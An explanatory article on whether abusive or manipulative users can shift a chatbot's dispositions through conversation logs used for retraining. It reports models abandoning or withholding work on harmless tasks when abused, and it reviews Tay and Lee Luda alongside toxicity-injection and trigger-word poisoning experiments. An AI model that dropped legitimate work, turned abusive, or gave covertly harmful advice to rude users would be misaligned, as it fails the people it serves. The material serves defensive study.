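# Can hostile or abusive users change a model's dispositions through its conversation logs?

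## How a conversation can end up changing a model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. The output depends on that text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its makers set during training and don't change while people use it. When a company trains a new version, the weights change, and this affects everyone who uses that version.

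Companies also keep the conversations. The stored record, with any ratings the user gave, is a deployment log, and companies use parts of it for further training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, and that business customers are exempt by default. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company, which makes Claude, uses chats for training if the user allows it. Neither document explains how a conversation becomes a training example, though almost everything below depends on that.

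Some users in these logs insult the model, threaten it or try to trick it. A model trained on their conversations could end up behaving differently toward everyone else. According to the usual account, this happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

### A change that ends with the conversation

An insulted model often does answer differently, and no training is needed for that. The insult is part of the text the model takes in before its next reply, so it affects the reply. Open a new conversation and the influence is gone. (Memory features, which carry notes from one chat to the next, can stretch it across a single person's account, but they leave the weights alone too.)

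An experiment by Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, shows how large the effect can be. They gave eight models harmless tasks, such as fixing code or planning something, and had the scripted user escalate over five messages from a neutral request to sustained abuse. Each model went through 48 of these conversations. The researchers counted how often a model said unconditionally that it would not continue. This never happened in the first three turns of the 384 conversations, but it happened four times in the fourth turn and 62 times in the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro quit in 24 of its 48 conversations, and four of the models never quit. Claude Fable 5 was one of those four, but in 42 conversations it stepped back while offering to help later, and only seven of its final replies contained any work on the task.

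In a smaller comparison, the user stayed frustrated but made no personal attacks. Models quit in one of 64 such conversations, compared with 11 of 96 abusive ones built on the same tasks. The two scripts differed in several other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the insults themselves mattered. The models were not trained between the first message and the fifth, so the same weights produced both the polite first answer and the refusal.

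*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured this kind of drift in three models' internal activity. It identified a direction that separates the usual assistant manner from other characters a model can play, and tracked where each reply fell along it. The content of the latest user message predicted much of the next reply's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but very little of the change from the previous reply (0.10). The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional troubles and the nature of AI, and did not involve abuse as such. Still, the result is consistent with the model responding mostly to what the user has just written, and not building up a reaction to earlier mistreatment.

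### What would count as a lasting change

A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model responds across many users and topics. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) has a handy notation for it: T(M, C) is the extent to which model M, placed in context C, shows trait T. Write C₀ for a neutral context, meaning an ordinary request from someone who is not hostile. The quantity of interest is then

$$\Delta = T(M_{\text{hostile}}, C_0) - T(M_{\text{ordinary}}, C_0)$$

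where the first model has gone through retraining on logs that include hostile users and the second through the same retraining on logs without them. If Δ is reliably different from zero, the disposition has shifted.

The second model is needed because retraining on any log changes a model somewhat. The neutral context is needed because a model might change only in how it responds to abuse. For example, it might become more curt with people who swear at it but treat everyone else exactly as before. Its weights would have changed permanently, but a polite user would never notice. In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) tested each retrained chatbot separately on 1,000 clean openings and 1,000 toxic ones. They measured the response toxicity rate, the percentage of test messages that draw a reply a classifier marks as toxic.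 For comparison, they also retrained on logs with no abuse in them.

Toxicity is only one choice of T. A model that never swears but has learned to abandon correct answers whenever someone objects would pass the toxicity test even though its disposition had changed.

### Which words the model learns to produce

The simplest way to train on a log is fine-tuning: further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The trainer strings a conversation together into one sequence of words x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. For each word, the model assigns a probability to it given everything earlier in the sequence. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

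$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \dots x_{t-1})$$

A word the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and a word it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6, so surprising words affect the model's update most. The loss mask mₜ is 1 for words the model should learn to produce and 0 for words it only reads.

Trainers of assistants normally set the mask to 0 on everything the user wrote. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) did so for its instruction-following models, and *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) does the same for user messages and the output of software tools. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the aim is to teach the model to produce responses rather than to predict user queries. For longer conversations, the textbook describes two common settings, which are to train on every model turn or only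 on the last one. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) trains only on the last turn and keeps the earlier dialogue as context.

An invented log makes this concrete. Someone asks at what temperature water boils at sea level. The model answers, correctly, 100 degrees Celsius. The user calls it a worthless heap of junk that gets everything wrong. The model replies that it is very sorry and will try to do better, and the user leaves. These are the values of the mask under three ways of copying that log:

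| Part of the log | Copy the human turns | Copy every model turn | Copy the last model turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Insult | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the two right-hand columns the insult has a mask of 0, so it adds no term to the loss, and training does not push the model toward calling anyone a heap of junk. But each term for the apology is the probability of an apologetic word *given* the question, the answer and the insult, so training makes an apology more likely after text like that. Because the same weights handle all text, the formula doesn't limit this change to replies to insults, and whether it spreads further has to be measured.

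There is good evidence that text of this kind, which the model reads before it replies, can determine how broadly the model applies what it learns in training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report it in *Inoculation Prompting*, a different paper from the one of the same title quoted above. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the resulting model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. They then trained a new model on the same answers, but began every conversation with an instruction to always speak Spanish. When tested without that instruction, the new model answered in English, though still often in capitals. They think the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

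If that finding also holds for abuse, which that study didn't test, then leaving an insult in the training example may limit the damage, because the model would learn to link a groveling or snappish reply to insults. An example that kept the reply but left out the insult would be more dangerous. This could happen by accident, since trainers often trim long conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), for instance, cuts the history to the last five messages. An earlier insult would be removed even if it were still affecting the model's tone.

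### Four routes from the log to the weights

The most direct route is to train the model to imitate its users, which made sense for chatbots built to make small talk. In the scheme that Weeks and colleagues studied, the operator periodically fine-tunes the chatbot on what its users wrote and leaves out the chatbot's own turns, so as not to reinforce its mistakes. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that a human turn is a fair model of what the chatbot might write if both sides chat as equals, but not if the human is giving instructions, because nobody wants the chatbot to issue instructions back.

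Training a model to copy the human turns in the boiling-water log teaches it to open with a question and to answer a correct statement of fact with an insult. This is the most direct form of the feared outcome, and the user needs no skill to cause it. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) show in *Flipping the Dialogue* how thoroughly a model can learn the human side. To build a realistic simulated user, they trained a model on the user turns of about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Its opening messages were as varied in wording as those of real people (94.55% distinct words, against 94.01%), whereas GPT-4o told to play a user scored 74.42%.

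Under the standard mask, a conversation can still change a model by training it to copy its own turns. Training on the example log teaches the model the answer, 100 degrees, and to apologize for a correct answer when someone is rude about it. If the model had snapped back, training on the log would teach it to do that instead.

There is a wrinkle, though, that tends to get lost in discussions of this route. Suppose the log comes from the very model now in training, and nobody has selected among the replies. For any given context x, the average push on the weights over all replies y is

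$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the quantity after it. Replies turn up in the log exactly as often as the model already produces them, so the pushes cancel on average. This holds under abuse as much as anywhere else. Chance imbalances in a finite log aside, something else has to break the tie: a person or a program keeps some replies and drops others, or the log comes from a different model than the one that learns from it.

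Logs from an old version of a model are commonly used to train a new one, and the results can be poor even without any hostility. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on replies that older ChatGPT models had given in a subset of WildChat. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its score on a test of following instructions fell from 81.9 to 73.2. They attribute the drops to the weaker models that wrote the replies and to the dissatisfaction users had voiced in more than half of the conversations. A user's anger is often a sign that the preceding reply was a poor example to train on.

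Explicit ratings are the third way a conversation can change a model. Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. If a user who has opted out of training presses either one, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Developers typically use ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply, and then tune the chatbot toward replies that score well. In the simplest version, the developer replaces the 1 in the loss mask with a positive number to make a reply more likely or a negative number to make it less likely.

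Suppose the user in the example gives the answer a thumbs-down and the apology a thumbs-up. Training on those ratings discourages a correct answer and encourages apologizing. A polite user who gave the same ratings would have the same effect, because the text of the insult plays no part. A reward model generalizes from its examples, so from this one it may learn mostly that short, confident answers score badly, and little about water. That lesson would show up on neutral prompts. Ratings are also scarce, so each one counts for more. In the logs of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues found a thumbs-up on 2.26% of the chatbot's messages.

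Reactions are far more common, because every user who writes another message has reacted in some way. So the last route is to use the next message to score the reply before it. A program might give the correct answer a score of −1 because of the insult that followed. The apology gets no score, because no message followed it.

The effect of hostile messages depends largely on which signal the program uses to judge replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several signals drawn from BlenderBot's logs, the crudest being whether the user replied at all. By that measure, an answer that draws an insult counts as a success, and an apology that ends the conversation counts as a failure. When they picked replies by this signal, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5% and the share of unfriendly ones from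 9% to 12.5%. Picking replies likely to get a joyful response cut the controversial share to 8.5%. They used the signals only to choose among 20 candidate replies and never changed the chatbot's weights, so the figures show which replies each signal favors but not how training on it would change the model.

Even a sensible method of interpreting user reactions will misread some of them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% carried no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Some of the negative messages came from people angry that the model had rightly refused a request. When the researchers built a reward model from about 186,000 labeled replies, they found and corrected some 572 such cases, roughly 0.3% of the total. Leaving these few cases uncorrected had a large effect. The reward model's accuracy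 at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless prompt rose from 72% to 97%, so it had become biased against refusing. These results describe a reward model, not a chatbot trained with it.

A user's reaction can also serve as a hint. The trainer shows the model the user's message, checks how it changes the probability of each word in the earlier reply, and trains the model toward the changed probabilities. After seeing "gets everything wrong", the model may well make "100" less likely and hedging more likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this method and acknowledge that it cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines hints with scores of +1, 0 or −1 and updates the model's weights while people are using the system.

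### Who the hostile users are

"Hostile" covers both abusive and manipulative behavior, which have different aims. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, distinguish insults and threats aimed at the model (abusive) from attempts to make it do something it otherwise wouldn't (manipulative). Manipulative behavior includes false claims of authority and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override a model's rules. The paper treats requests for violent or sexual material separately, which is sensible because a person can make them politely.

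The researchers searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare models. At least one of their two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages, but many of these were erotica, role-play or false alarms. After correcting for the detectors' errors, they estimate that about 0.9% of user messages, or some 13,500, contained mistreatment aimed at the assistant. The website draws people who like to probe models, so this figure is weak evidence about an ordinary assistant. A small check also suggested that the detectors miss some cases.

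Manipulation and aggressive demands are most common in the opening message, at 1.14%, and halve by the next one. Insults and threats start at 0.84% and rise to 1.25% by the twelfth message. Zeng and colleagues attribute the first pattern to prepared misuse and the second to mounting frustration, which seems right. They also found hostility after 3.16% of the model's apologies, compared with 1.66% of its other replies. A bad answer could easily cause both the apology and the hostility, and models that apologize more receive less abuse, so this doesn't show that apologies provoke people.

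Much abuse probably comes from people frustrated by the model's mistakes. Someone who writes "I asked for yes or no, you idiot" is rude but right, and the message contains the correction a developer would want. Someone who sets out to corrupt the model is engaged in data poisoning, which means deliberately placing examples in the training data to change what the model learns, and may never use a rude word. Many people fall between these two groups. Someone who pastes in a jailbreak to get a banned story written isn't trying to change the next version of the model, but the log can still influence it.

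Logs don't show users' motives, and the training loss has no term for them. A developer can check whether a complaint fits the reply, whether it stops once the model fixes the problem, and whether the same text keeps arriving from many accounts. None of these checks is decisive. In the data of Zeng and colleagues, 37.4% of flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones, and much of that duplication came from people sharing the same jailbreaks. Filtering out every rude message also removes justified complaints. Saboteurs can't write the model's turns or choose the training method, and they control only their own messages, their own ratings and as many accounts as they can open.

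## Microsoft's Tay, 2016

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Anyone could type "repeat after me" and Tay would post whatever came next. Most retellings don't separate these dictated posts from the claim that the abuse changed how Tay talked to everyone else, for which there is little evidence.

### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March and aimed it at Americans between 18 and 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and lines by professional comedians, and they planned for it to learn more language from its users. Microsoft's launch pitch, quoted in Fortune (2016), was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

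In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote that the team had prepared Tay by building in a lot of filtering, running user studies with diverse groups, and stress-testing it under various conditions. Company sources told BuzzFeed News about filters for vulgarity (*How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*).

Within hours, Tay was denying the Holocaust, praising Hitler and calling feminism a cancer. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off shortly after midnight, having posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 a minute over roughly 16 hours. Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets. That Friday, Lee apologized, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and took full responsibility for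 not foreseeing the attack.

Microsoft put Tay back online once, by accident, during testing on 30 March. Fortune (2016) reported that Tay posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, flooding the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

### What users dictated and what Tay composed

The most detailed timeline comes from Russell Thomas, who went through threads on the anonymous message board 4chan for his blog *Exploring Possibility Space* (2016). The first thread about Tay started at 11:00 on launch day. For almost six hours, users there provoked the bot more or less at random. This amused them but, in Thomas's reading, did not corrupt the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered "repeat after me" by chance, and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board.

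In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to draw an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then switched to "repeat after me" and got the remark. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. Tay also had a picture game, in which it circled a face in a photo and posted a caption over it, and people abused this in the same way by sending in photos of Hitler.

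A tweet that a user dictated to Tay is not evidence that Tay learned from it. A program built to repeat text on command can do so as soon as it goes online, and this affects later users only if the program also stores the text and reuses it. Thomas first wrote that Tay did reuse dictated phrases in later conversations, but he looked for examples, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day.

But users didn't dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets. In an otherwise unremarkable chat, someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When a reporter for MIT Technology Review told Tay that it probably couldn't summarize a Wikipedia entry, it replied with a remark about rape and Taylor Swift. These tweets are the ones that matter for the question of learning, because the people talking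 to Tay had done little or nothing to provoke them.

The Gervais tweet shows that Tay could produce such a sentence unprompted, but it doesn't prove that Tay had internalized what the trolls taught it, as IEEE Spectrum claims. The article identifies no user who had told Tay anything similar. Thomas thought the tweet looked like the ordinary output of a program that combines phrases from a large body of text. He suggested that if Tay had been asked whether Gervais was a Christian, it might have answered that Gervais learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

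In *TayAndYou*, Stephen Merity, writing as Smerity, argues that Tay was toxic before its public release and may not have learned from its conversations at all. If the phrases were already in its training data, users didn't need to teach them to it. He shows that a seemingly witty reply used the same words as a tweet from a month earlier, and he argues that most of the replies that drew attention were near-copies of old tweets. The match is hard to explain except as copying, but it doesn't show where Tay's other 96,000 tweets came from, and Merity, like everyone else, was guessing about the software.

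The best single example on the other side is in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Trust Case Study 1* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case. A troll tweeted to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon stated this claim as fact. The case doesn't specify whether Tay was answering the troll or tweeting to somebody else. Repeating the claim to somebody else would look a lot like learning, but if Tay was answering the troll, it may only have echoed the message in front of it, as chatbots often do.

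Tay's opinions were also too inconsistent to count as a disposition. The Verge found that over 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also posted "i love feminism now". When users sent it the name Bruce Jenner, it called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one reply and denied that she was a woman in another, and nobody had asked it to repeat either line. This is roughly what one would expect from a program drawing on many people's tweets, some of them hateful, rather than from one that abuse had pushed steadily in one direction.

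### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft gave the common story some support. In an email to reporters the day after the launch, it wrote that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" and that these responses reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with Tay. In another statement that week, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which fits the repeat function at least as well as learning.

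Lee's apology referred to a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not name the attack. The BBC's report *Tay* noted at the time that he hadn't elaborated on the vulnerability. Microsoft also did not say whether anything in Tay changed during those 16 hours. If something did, it could have been the model's weights or just a growing store of sentences to reuse. Microsoft did not disclose what share of the tweets were offensive, or how many of the offensive tweets were dictated by users.

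Outsiders guessed at how Tay worked. Dennis Mortensen, who ran a company that made a scheduling assistant, thought Tay probably kept adding its own conversations to the text it drew on. He based this on Microsoft's earlier work, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version, wrote that Tay was "a search engine", not AI. The two accounts differ, and neither offered evidence from inside the system.

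Later retellings dropped the uncertainty. The security organization MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on Tay, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, presents as fact that attackers used "repeat after me" to skew Tay's dataset and that Tay then repeated the language to innocent users. Thomas had looked for evidence that Tay learned this way and found none.

Even so, Tay may well have learned from its abusers, since Microsoft built it to learn from users. To find out, one would need to send the same harmless messages to Tay and to a copy that the trolls never reached, then compare the replies. Weeks and colleagues later made a comparison of this kind with other chatbots, but nobody published one for Tay.

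A lesser-known bot is a better example of what people think happened to Tay. Thomas quotes a developer on the forum Hacker News whose chatbot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer checked the logs and traced its anti-Asian remarks to one vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running instead of wiping it, and some months later its racist remarks were rarer but had not stopped. The anecdote is anonymous, but the developer had access to the logs and found a specific source in them, which no one outside Microsoft could do for Tay.

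### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Tay's failure was foreseeable even if its details weren't. They define learning software as any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Ordinary software is tested before release and its code then stays fixed, but learning software keeps changing its code after release. Its developers rarely understand it well enough to predict what it will become, so they should expect its behavior to surprise them. The three had published a version of this warning in 2008.

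On this view, Lee's defense counts against Microsoft. The company filtered and stress-tested Tay because it knew that harm was possible, then released the bot without knowing the range of things it might do. Miller and colleagues call this reckless. They want developers to control what such software learns from at first, and they want something like the review boards that approve university experiments on people. They also think Microsoft should have had people monitoring Tay for at least the first 24 hours, so that the public would not see the offensive tweets and the trolls would not find out whether their attack had worked.

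That last proposal works only if someone approves each tweet before it goes out. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet, this would have taken about 17 people reading without a break. That is expensive, but Microsoft could have afforded it, and it could also have had Tay tweet less.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that learning caused the trouble. If the main problem was a command that made Tay repeat anything, then Microsoft missed an ordinary defect that someone could have found by typing three words. Thomas took this view. He guessed that the command was left over from early development and blamed poor quality control for the failure to remove it. Fortune instead described it as a deliberate way to keep people chatting, like a similar feature in the older chatbot SmarterChild. Miller and colleagues would still be right that Microsoft should have expected an attack,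 but the special unpredictability of learning software would have little to do with what went wrong.

Microsoft did have a reason for confidence, since it had already released similar bots in China and Japan without anything like this happening.

### XiaoIce

The Chinese bot was XiaoIce, which Microsoft released in May 2014, according to *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018). Lee wrote in his apology that some 40 million people were using it. By 2018 it had reached more than 660 million users, its makers report in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018).

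The contrast between Tay and XiaoIce is weak evidence that Chinese users were nicer, though the BBC came close to that conclusion when it suggested that Western audiences react very differently to a chatbot they can influence. Tay's offensive replies were public tweets, which trolls could screenshot and pass around. XiaoIce's users exchanged messages with it on their phones, often about a broken heart or a lost job, according to a New York Times description quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Someone in that situation has little reason to try to make the bot praise Hitler and no crowd to impress. The two bots may also have differed in their filters, or in whether they would repeat text on command.

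XiaoIce reused its past conversations after filtering them. Zhou and colleagues optimized it for the number of turns per session, which averaged 23. By that measure, an abusive session of forty turns scores higher than a pleasant one of ten. Hostile users therefore had a possible way to influence XiaoIce, yet it avoided a failure like Tay's in the period Lee described. Filtering may be part of the reason, but nobody can say how much it helped without comparing XiaoIce to a version that skipped filtering.

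### Lee Luda

People quickly apply the Tay story to other bots, as they did with South Korea's Lee Luda. The startup Scatter Lab released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and it drew more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Some users sexually harassed it and swapped tips for doing so, while others posted screenshots in which it called lesbians disgusting. Scatter Lab suspended Luda in January 2021. Vice's headline, listed in the AI Incident Database's entry on Luda, described a chatbot shut down after "learning to talk like a racist asshole".

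In this case, there is a public account of how the bot worked because South Korea's privacy regulator investigated. Its findings appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app. The company had collected the messages through two of its other apps without proper consent. It then programmed Luda to reply by picking a message from a database of 100 million written by women in their twenties.

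Luda's replies were sentences that real women had written in private chats. A user who insulted Luda might get a nastier one of these sentences back, because the program chose its answer partly by matching it to the insult. But the insult wasn't added to the database unless Scatter Lab put it there. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that it had done this. In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021), he rejected the comparison with Tay and said that Luda would not immediately apply its conversations with users to its learning system. Kim had an interest in saying so, but the regulator's description of the design fits his account.

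*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) classifies 639 screenshots of chats with Luda that people posted to a Korean forum in the first eight days of January, before trolls arrived there in large numbers. About 23% of the chats involved hate speech, controversial social issues or sexual harassment. In some of the chats about hate speech or social issues, Luda raised the controversial material first, with a user who wasn't testing it and who then posted about it in astonishment. People share the screenshots that surprise them, so the sample can't show how often this happened, but it does show that Luda could produce offensive material from its database without a hostile user.

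Kim planned to train Luda on the hostile attacks, with signals to mark what was acceptable and what wasn't, and to apply the first results within three months.

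## An experiment with chatbots retrained on abusive users

Weeks and colleagues used two other chatbots to make the comparison that is missing for Tay. They retrained each one on conversations with automated users, some of them abusive, and then checked how it treated polite people. The chatbots started insulting polite people only when the log contained a great deal of abuse, but far less was enough to make them hostile to people who were hostile first.

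### How the experiment worked

The smaller chatbot, DD-BART, had 140 million weights. Weeks and colleagues built it by training BART, a general language model, on 13,118 everyday conversations from websites for English learners. The larger one was a ready-made version of Meta's BlenderBot with 400 million weights.

For each chatbot, the researchers generated 24,000 conversations of ten turns, with other BlenderBot models playing the friendly users. A hostile program took part in a chosen share of the conversations, called the injection rate, and was abusive in every one of its turns. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on only the user turns, with up to three preceding turns as context for each.

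This way of retraining comes from Hancock, Bordes and colleagues' *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). Their chatbot copies a user's message only if it predicts that the user is satisfied. Otherwise it asks what it should have said and learns from the answer. Weeks and colleagues skipped the satisfaction check because their retrained chatbots talked well enough without it. The check might have kept out much of the abuse, since an insult is a fairly clear sign of dissatisfaction. But Hancock and colleagues did not inspect or clean the answers to the chatbot's question, so a hostile user could have answered with an insult.

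Weeks and colleagues retrained each chatbot five times at every injection rate from 0 to 40%, using a different random half of the examples each time. The friendly test messages came from a collection of polite small talk. The toxic ones came from Reddit threads in which a toxic message had drawn a toxic reply, so they were unusually provocative. The classifier that judged whether replies were toxic rarely flags a harmless comment but misses about a third of the toxic ones in its own test data, so the rates below are more likely too low than too high.

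### How much abuse it took

The table shows response toxicity rates for the hostile program that did the most damage overall, a chatbot that Weeks and colleagues trained on toxic Reddit comments.

| Injection rate | DD-BART, friendly messages | DD-BART, toxic messages | BlenderBot, friendly messages | BlenderBot, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
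| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

The top row shows the same retraining with friendly users only, after which DD-BART gave no toxic replies to polite messages. At an injection rate of 30%, it gave toxic replies to more than one in five, which is a change of disposition. At 40%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 35% of polite messages and BlenderBot to 9%.

Ordinary users are unlikely to produce a log in which 30% of conversations are abusive, though a coordinated group might produce one on a small service. The 1% row is closer to the share of mistreatment that Zeng and colleagues estimated in real logs.

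At 1%, DD-BART gave six toxic replies to 5,000 friendly messages, up from none when the log contained no abuse, and BlenderBot gave ten, up from two. The increase is probably real but tiny. But when the messages were toxic, DD-BART gave about 15 times as many toxic replies as it had without abuse in the log, and BlenderBot gave eight times as many.

### Why polite users were mostly spared

The mix of training examples explains much of this pattern. Each conversation supplied five user turns to copy. Suppose the hostile program wrote all five in one conversation out of a hundred. Its first insult follows friendly text, but each of the other four has an insult among the three turns before it. The other 99 conversations supply 495 friendly replies to friendly text.

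The training data therefore contain one insult in 496 replies to friendly text, but every reply to an insult is another insult, with no examples of a calm reply. A chatbot that learned these proportions would almost never insult polite people but would always insult people who insulted it.

At an injection rate of 30%, the same count gives 30 insults among 380 replies to friendly text, or 7.9%, close to BlenderBot's measured rate of 7.6%. The match must be partly luck, because DD-BART's rate was almost three times as high. Still, the count shows why a small amount of abuse affects hostile conversations first, and why the effect on friendly ones grows as the share of abuse rises.

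If this explanation is right, training a model on abuse that always follows provocation should not make it abusive to polite users, even if the training data contains a lot of abuse. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Optimus*. They also used an injection rate of 30%, which here means that 30% of the training examples had a toxic reply. But they took these examples from existing collections of toxic exchanges, so each toxic reply followed the text it had originally answered rather than friendly small talk. After training, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 14% of toxic messages, BART to 23%, and LLaMA-2-Chat, a larger model that Meta had trained to be safe, to 51%. Without the toxic examples, the rates were 5%, 3% and 9%. For non-toxic messages, the rate stayed at about zero in all three models.

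So abusers who insult the chatbot without warning probably do the most harm to polite users. Someone who loses their temper halfway through an already unpleasant conversation mostly teaches the chatbot how to behave in unpleasant conversations.

An experiment by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other of the two papers called *Inoculation Prompting*, further supports this. They trained a model on about 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. In some runs, they added an instruction to each training prompt to write a mean or harassing reply. With four of the five instructions they tried, the trained model was less toxic than one trained on the same replies without an added instruction. An insult earlier in a conversation may work much like such an instruction.

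Weeks and colleagues also showed that the learned behavior can be narrow. In a second attack, they used the hostile program to try to tie abuse to a single harmless word. At an injection rate of 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of friendly messages containing the word and to 1.3% of those without it. An operator who tested this chatbot with ordinary polite messages would have seen little wrong, and its coherence and grammar scores barely changed.

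A much newer model has learned a conditional reaction to insults from a similarly small amount of hostile data. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of them, the person giving advice is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. As in the abusive logs, none of the stories showed anyone taking an insult well. The model was learning to write stories, not copying its users, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real logs would have this effect, but it does show that the conditional pattern isn't limited to small chatbots.

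### Insults that fit the conversation

Weeks and colleagues compared three sources of abuse. One was a random draw from 1,351 abusive tweets, with no regard for what the chatbot had just said. The second was their Reddit-trained chatbot, and the third was GPT-J, a general language model with 6 billion weights, which they instructed to be rude. These are the results for friendly messages at an injection rate of 30%:

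| Source of the abuse | DD-BART | BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Random abusive tweets | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Reddit-trained chatbot | 22.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-J | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Their explanation is that abuse is easier to learn when it responds to the conversation. This makes sense given how training works. If someone mentions their house and gets an insult about the house, the chatbot can learn a connection between the message and the reply, and apply it to a message about a car. A random tweet has no such connection to the message before it, so the chatbot can learn only that any one of 1,351 tweets might come next, each with a small probability.

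But GPT-J also responded to what the chatbot had just said, and on friendly messages it did only slightly more damage than the random tweets, so relevance can't fully explain the gap. Part of it may come from how the researchers measured toxicity. They used the same classifier to select the Reddit comments used to train their hostile chatbot, to pick out its most toxic replies, and to score the results. The hostile chatbot's replies therefore contained the kind of abuse that the classifier detects best.

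The advantage was also much smaller on toxic test messages, so a simple method is apparently enough for someone who wants a chatbot to respond rudely to rude messages. At 30%, random tweets raised BlenderBot's rate to 37%, while the Reddit-trained chatbot raised it to 40% and GPT-J to 43%. At 1%, random tweets affected DD-BART more than the Reddit-trained chatbot did (13.8% against 9.6%).

### Does earlier training on good conversation protect a chatbot?

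BlenderBot held up better than DD-BART on friendly messages, and Weeks and colleagues suspect its earlier training is the reason. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) describe training BlenderBot first on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on four smaller collections of conversations by paid volunteers, who were told not to use toxic language. The volunteers got to know each other, comforted someone in a difficult situation, discussed a topic in depth, or mixed all three.

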